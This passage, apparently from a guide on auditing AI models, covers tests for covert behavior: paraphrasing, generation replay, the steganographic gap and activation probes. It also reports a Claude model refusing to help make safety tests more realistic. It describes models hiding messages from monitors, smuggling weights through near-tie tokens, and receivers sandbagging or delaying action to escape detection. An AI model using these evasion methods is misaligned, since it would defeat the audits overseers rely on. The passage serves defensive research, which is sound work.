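If the anomaly appeared in a single transcript, the auditor can send the same prompt many times. Failing to reproduce it is weak evidence against rare behavior, since a behavior that occurs in 1% of replies has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 replies.

Reproducing an anomaly rules out chance but not harmless causes. ChatGPT's goblins, for example, were reproducible but had a harmless cause. An auditor who controls the system can change one thing at a time, such as the model version, temperature, server, serving software, watermark or subject of the prompts, and see whether the anomaly goes away. An outside auditor can check whether the anomaly began with a change in the provider's changelog, and compare the API with the finished product. Finding the source may not show whether the anomaly is harmless, because one that appears on only one server could come from a bug or from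 an attacker who controls that server.

### A hypothesis that a test can contradict

Suppose a customer-service model writes notes for a second agent, which decides on refunds. The lists in its notes have begun to switch between hyphens and asterisks with no obvious pattern. One hypothesis specific enough to test is that the model uses asterisks to signal to the refund agent which customers have threatened to complain. "The model is hiding something" would be too vague. The harmless alternative is that an update made the formatting less consistent.

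The auditor can now replace every asterisk with a hyphen before the refund agent reads the notes. If the markers carry a message, the refunds should change. Suppose the auditor expects a clear change 80% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 5% of the time if it isn't. A change would multiply the odds of covert behavior by 16, and no change would divide them by almost 5. The auditor should write these expectations down before running the test, since it is easy to explain almost any result as covert behavior afterwards.

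Fine-tuning helps test for sandbagging much as repeated queries help test for watermarks. Four other methods are useful mainly in testing for hidden messages and hidden reasoning.

### Paraphrasing the text

If the auditor doesn't know where a message might be, another model can rewrite the whole text in different words. That should destroy a message that depends on exact wording, and any agent that relied on the message should then do worse. The test can work even against a distribution-preserving encoding, because it measures the text's effect rather than its statistics. But if the intended reader is an outsider, the auditor may destroy the message without seeing any effect.

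In *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*, Roger (2025) applied the test to written reasoning. Roger had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase 10,000 correct math solutions written by an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then trained one copy of the base model to imitate the originals and another to imitate the paraphrases. The two copies solved new problems almost equally well, which suggests that the exact wording contributed little.

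That conclusion depends on how much of a hidden code the paraphrasing would have removed. In a reply to a reader, Roger estimated that the paraphrasing broke at least a fifth of any link between wording and reasoning. If so, hidden reasoning could account for at most five times the observed gap, or about 7 percentage points of accuracy, while written reasoning as a whole added more than 50. Roger based the estimate of a fifth on looking at the paraphrases and did not measure it.

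Anwar and colleagues measured how well six known codes survive paraphrasing. They trained a model to write summaries of loan applications that secretly encoded the applicant's nationality, and to decide on each loan from the summary alone. Nationality determined the correct decision, and the financial details alone allowed only about 70% accuracy. The model reached 100% with each code. The table shows its accuracy after two kinds of paraphrasing.

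| How the summary showed nationality | Mild paraphrase | Aggressive paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Headings in capitals or lower case | 100% | 61% |
| Numbered or dashed lists | 96% | 74% |
| "Employment" or "job" | 84% | 38% |
| Active or passive voice | 50% | 52% |
| Neutral summary or made-up risk categories | 100% | 95% |
| Favorable or unfavorable view of the same facts | 100% | 100% |

The mild paraphraser, based on Roger's prompt, removed only one of the six codes. Neither paraphraser had much effect on the last two, because those codes are part of the text's meaning, which a good paraphrase preserves. An unchanged result after paraphrasing is therefore weak evidence that a text contains no code.

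The aggressive paraphraser could also cause false alarms. It damaged the content of 16% of the summaries, for example by turning annual expenses of $18,742 into monthly ones. When it paraphrased summaries with no code, a separate model's accuracy on loans that should have been rejected fell from 67% to 59%. An auditor could easily mistake such a drop for the loss of a hidden message. To avoid this, the auditor can paraphrase similar harmless texts and measure how much less useful they become.

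Anwar and colleagues conclude that the paraphrase-and-retrain test, which Anthropic also used on Claude Opus 4.6, is a poor way to look for hidden reasoning. They acknowledge that codes a model develops on its own may be more fragile than the ones they taught. A narrow edit, such as replacing asterisks with hyphens, avoids much of the problem because it removes the suspected code completely and leaves the content intact.

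### Replaying the generation

An auditor with the model's weights can check the tokens directly by regenerating them on a trusted copy of the model. The copy should pick the same tokens if it has the same weights, prompt, settings and seed, which is the value that determines the sampler's pseudo-random numbers. If a token differs, either something interfered with the choice or a rounding difference reversed a near tie.

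*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) uses this to limit an attacker who controls a company's server and smuggles out the model's weights in its replies. The company logs each prompt, reply and seed, and a separate server checks a random sample. The checking server feeds the logged reply to a trusted copy of the model and works out which token the seed should have produced at each position, given the logged tokens before it. It doesn't generate a new reply, because one different token would change everything after it.

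The check has to allow for rounding. In the four-token example, suppose the random number is 0.43 and the stretch for "all" ends at 0.44. If rounding typically shifts the number's position by about 0.01, a trusted copy would pick "all" 84% of the time and "the" 16% of the time, so the check should accept either. If the number is 0.20, it should accept only "all". Rinberg and colleagues describe such a score, but used an equivalent one in their experiments because their software samples tokens differently.

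An attacker who wants to avoid detection can hide information only where the check accepts more than one token. If it accepts $k$ tokens, the choice carries at most $\log_2 k$ bits. About 2% of tokens in the experiments were near ties. If the check accepts two tokens at each near tie, a 500-token reply can hide about 10 bits.

The scores weren't perfectly calibrated. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 0.1% of correctly sampled tokens received the worst possible score. Rinberg and colleagues therefore call a low-scoring token "dangerous" only if it is also outside the model's most probable tokens (the top eight in their main results). They call other low-scoring tokens "suspicious". With this rule, they limited hidden information to under 0.5% of what an unchecked server could send. Stealing a one-terabyte model would then take over 200 days instead of about one.

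The paper's abstract gives the false-alarm rate as under 1%, but its list of contributions gives it as 0.01%. The difference matters because the check runs on every token. If errors were independent, a harmless 500-token reply would have a 99% chance of at least one false alarm at a rate of 1%, and a 5% chance at 0.01%.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found that between 41% and 87% of harmless replies contained at least one mismatched token, depending on the model. They turned the earlier rule into a continuous alarm that goes off at the first dangerous token, a choice that Rinberg and colleagues had left open. This alarm flagged at least 98% of harmless streams of 250 replies. It also missed every attack by attackers who didn't know the seed, because they used only probable tokens, which the rule never classifies as dangerous.

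Their own test combines evidence from many replies into a score. Suppose a large mismatch, one that rounding rarely explains, occurs in 10% of harmless replies and would occur in 30% of tampered ones. The score starts at 1, triples after each reply with a large mismatch, and is multiplied by 7/9 after any other reply. These multipliers are likelihood ratios, and they average 1 on harmless replies. If all the replies are harmless, the chance that the score ever reaches 200 is therefore at most one in 200, however long the monitoring continues. If the server is tampering, the score will typically reach 200 after about 35 replies.

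Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues use seven sizes of mismatch and adjust the multipliers as they go. They used 125 harmless replies to choose the sizes and another 125 to measure how often each size occurred. The chance of any false alarm is at most 1%, including a 0.5% allowance for errors in that measurement, as long as the prompts and software stay the same. Each reply counts as one observation, so dependence between tokens doesn't matter.

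The new test caught every attacker who didn't know the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 replies, and flagged no harmless streams. An attacker who knows the seed can hide bits only in near ties, which is harder to detect. The test caught such an attacker on Qwen3-32B at 0.026 bits per token, after a median of 85 replies, but never on Qwen3-30B-A3B, even at 0.030 bits per token. At that rate, stealing the weights would take an enormous amount of text, but a 128-bit password would fit into about 4,200 tokens.

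Replay tests the server, not the model. If the model has learned to hide messages, the trusted copy has too, and it will reproduce the same tokens. A clean replay is therefore good evidence against tampering but almost no evidence about the model's own behavior. Even a large number of mismatches doesn't prove an attack, since bugs can cause them too. The bug that put Thai characters into Claude's answers would probably have made them fail the check, and Rinberg and colleagues present finding bugs as a second use for it.

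### Comparing agents that can and can't decode the text

Anwar and colleagues propose a test that checks who benefits from reading the text. This avoids the circular search for a sample of harmless reasoning. Even a trustworthy sample from one model might not suit another, because ordinary reasoning differs so much between models.

Let $U$ be an agent's performance on some task, such as its accuracy. The value of a text to an agent is the improvement it brings:

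$$I = U(\text{with the text}) - U(\text{without it})$$

The auditor measures this for the suspected receiver and for a trusted agent of similar ability that doesn't know the code. The steganographic gap is the difference:

$$\Delta = I_{\text{receiver}} - I_{\text{trusted}}$$

Dividing the gap by $I_{\text{receiver}}$ normalizes it, so that it is 0 if the text helps both agents equally and 1 if it helps only the receiver. In a test for hidden reasoning, the receiver is the model that wrote the text. For instance, if the strange words in o3's reasoning carried hidden content, they should help o3 more than they help an equally capable model.

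In one experiment, a model learned to track coin flips with code words, writing "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails. Its reasoning raised its own accuracy by 52 percentage points but raised the accuracy of a model that had not learned the code words by only about 4, a normalized gap of 0.92. A model that had learned only "Sun" and "Moon" gained 37 points, which lowered the gap to 0.29. When a model read its own reasoning, the gap was about zero. Giving a trusted model more time to think also reduced the gap, because it began to work out the code.

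The gap also exposed all six codes in the loan experiment, including the two that survived both paraphrasers. But one result was partly a false alarm, because the trusted model was unfamiliar with the style of the summaries with capitalized or lower-case headings. It scored only 48% on them, against 68% on ordinary summaries. When it rewrote them in its own style first, it scored 65%, and the gap fell from 52 points to 35.

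More generally, a gap can appear because the text hides a message or because the trusted agent is too weak to use the text. Anwar and colleagues suggest trying several trusted agents, since a gap that persists with very capable ones is stronger evidence of a hidden message. They tested codes that they had created or taught, so their results don't show how often the ordinary reasoning of current models would cause a false alarm.

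The test can also miss a message if the auditor picks the wrong task. Anwar and colleagues scrambled the letters in a model's reasoning on math problems but left the digits intact. The gap was near zero when the task was to solve the problems, but large when the task was to detect whether the model had written that it was being tested. A receiver could also hide the gap by underperforming on purpose, or by waiting until the test is over to act on a message.

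### Probing internal activations

A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of a model's internal activations to predict something, such as whether a statement is a lie. It can reveal information that the model uses but that doesn't appear in its output.

Westphal and colleagues fine-tuned models to leak a four-letter secret from the prompt. Their scheme divides the vocabulary into two halves, and the model hides one bit in each of 32 tokens by picking from one half or the other. The best version hid all 32 bits correctly in 78% of test replies. Probes on the later layers recovered the secret with up to 33% higher accuracy in the fine-tuned models than in the original ones. The probes worked even when nobody could decode the secret from the text.

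An auditor can run this test by planting known secrets in prompts, but has to guess what kind of information the model leaks. Harmless training could also cause a false alarm. For example, a model that has learned to repeat order numbers would probably carry them through to its later layers too. The auditor should therefore compare the suspect model's probe result with results from both the original model and a model fine-tuned for a similar but harmless task.

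Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes how researchers used activations to investigate a strange reply. Claude had refused to help make safety tests more realistic, writing that this would undermine safety evaluations. Since the request was meant to improve those evaluations, the researchers wondered whether Claude's reason was a false cover story. If it was, activation patterns linked to concealment or false excuses should have appeared as Claude gave it. The researchers found only patterns that had already been active while Claude read the request, which was about keeping a model from noticing that it was being tested. This result fits better with the harmless explanation that Claude had mistaken the request for a harmful one. How much better is unclear without knowing how often these patterns appear in real cover stories.

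Probes can also respond to unusual text in a model's input instead of the behavior they are meant to detect, as the best activation-based detector in the simulated committees largely did. Investigators should therefore measure a probe's false-alarm rate on harmless cases with equally unusual prompts.

### Combining the evidence

In the earlier example of a million transcripts, an alarm was 99 times likelier for a covert transcript and raised the probability of covert behavior from one in 10,000 to about 1%. Suppose an independent follow-up now gives a result that is 50 times likelier if the behavior is covert. The odds are then

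$$\frac{1}{9{,}999}\times 99\times 50\approx 0.495$$

which is a probability of about 33%. Counting cases gives the same answer. The first test flagged 99 covert transcripts and 9,999 harmless ones. If the follow-up flags half of the covert ones and 1% of the harmless ones, about 50 covert and 100 harmless transcripts remain.

The multiplication is valid only if the follow-up is as reliable on transcripts flagged by the first test as on others. Suppose the first test measures perplexity and the follow-up is a paraphrase test. Dense technical writing has high perplexity, and paraphrasers easily garble it. If such writing caused half of the 9,999 false alarms, and the follow-up flags half of those technical transcripts, about 2,550 harmless transcripts remain flagged instead of 100. The probability is then only about 2%, even though the follow-up may still flag just 1% of *all* harmless transcripts.

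The auditor should therefore measure the follow-up's false-alarm rate on harmless transcripts that have already failed the first test. If it flagged none of about 300 such transcripts, that would be evidence of a rate below 1%. The auditor should also choose a follow-up whose weaknesses differ from those of the first test. Replay, for example, doesn't depend on whether a text is technical.

A negative follow-up result changes the probability of covert behavior less than a positive one does. If the follow-up detects only half of covert cases, a negative result lowers that probability from about 1% to 0.5%.

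The starting probability, or prior, matters as much as the tests. The same two test results give an 83% probability of hidden behavior if the prior is one in 1,000, but 5% if it is one in 100,000. Karpov concluded in February 2026 that AI agents didn't yet need monitoring for hidden messages, which supports a low prior for the models of that time. Newer models are better at hiding things, so auditors should revise the prior as models' abilities change.

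### What a report of an anomaly should contain

A reader needs the following to judge a reported anomaly:

- The model version, dates, prompts, sampling settings, and serving hardware and software, as far as the auditor knows them.
- The original outputs, and how the auditor came to examine them.
- The statistic and threshold, whether the auditor chose them before seeing the data, and how many other tests the auditor ran.
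- The source and size of the baseline, with the number of false alarms as well as the rate.
- The size of the difference, not just its p-value.
- The detection rate, and the kind of covert behavior used to measure it.
- The result on fresh data.
- The harmless causes that the auditor checked, how, and which ones remain possible.
- The covert hypothesis, including what information the model is supposed to hide, where, and for whom.
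- Every follow-up test, including those that found nothing, with the probability of its result under each explanation and any weakness it shares with the first test.
- The final probability for several priors, so that readers who disagree about how common covert behavior is can find their own answer.
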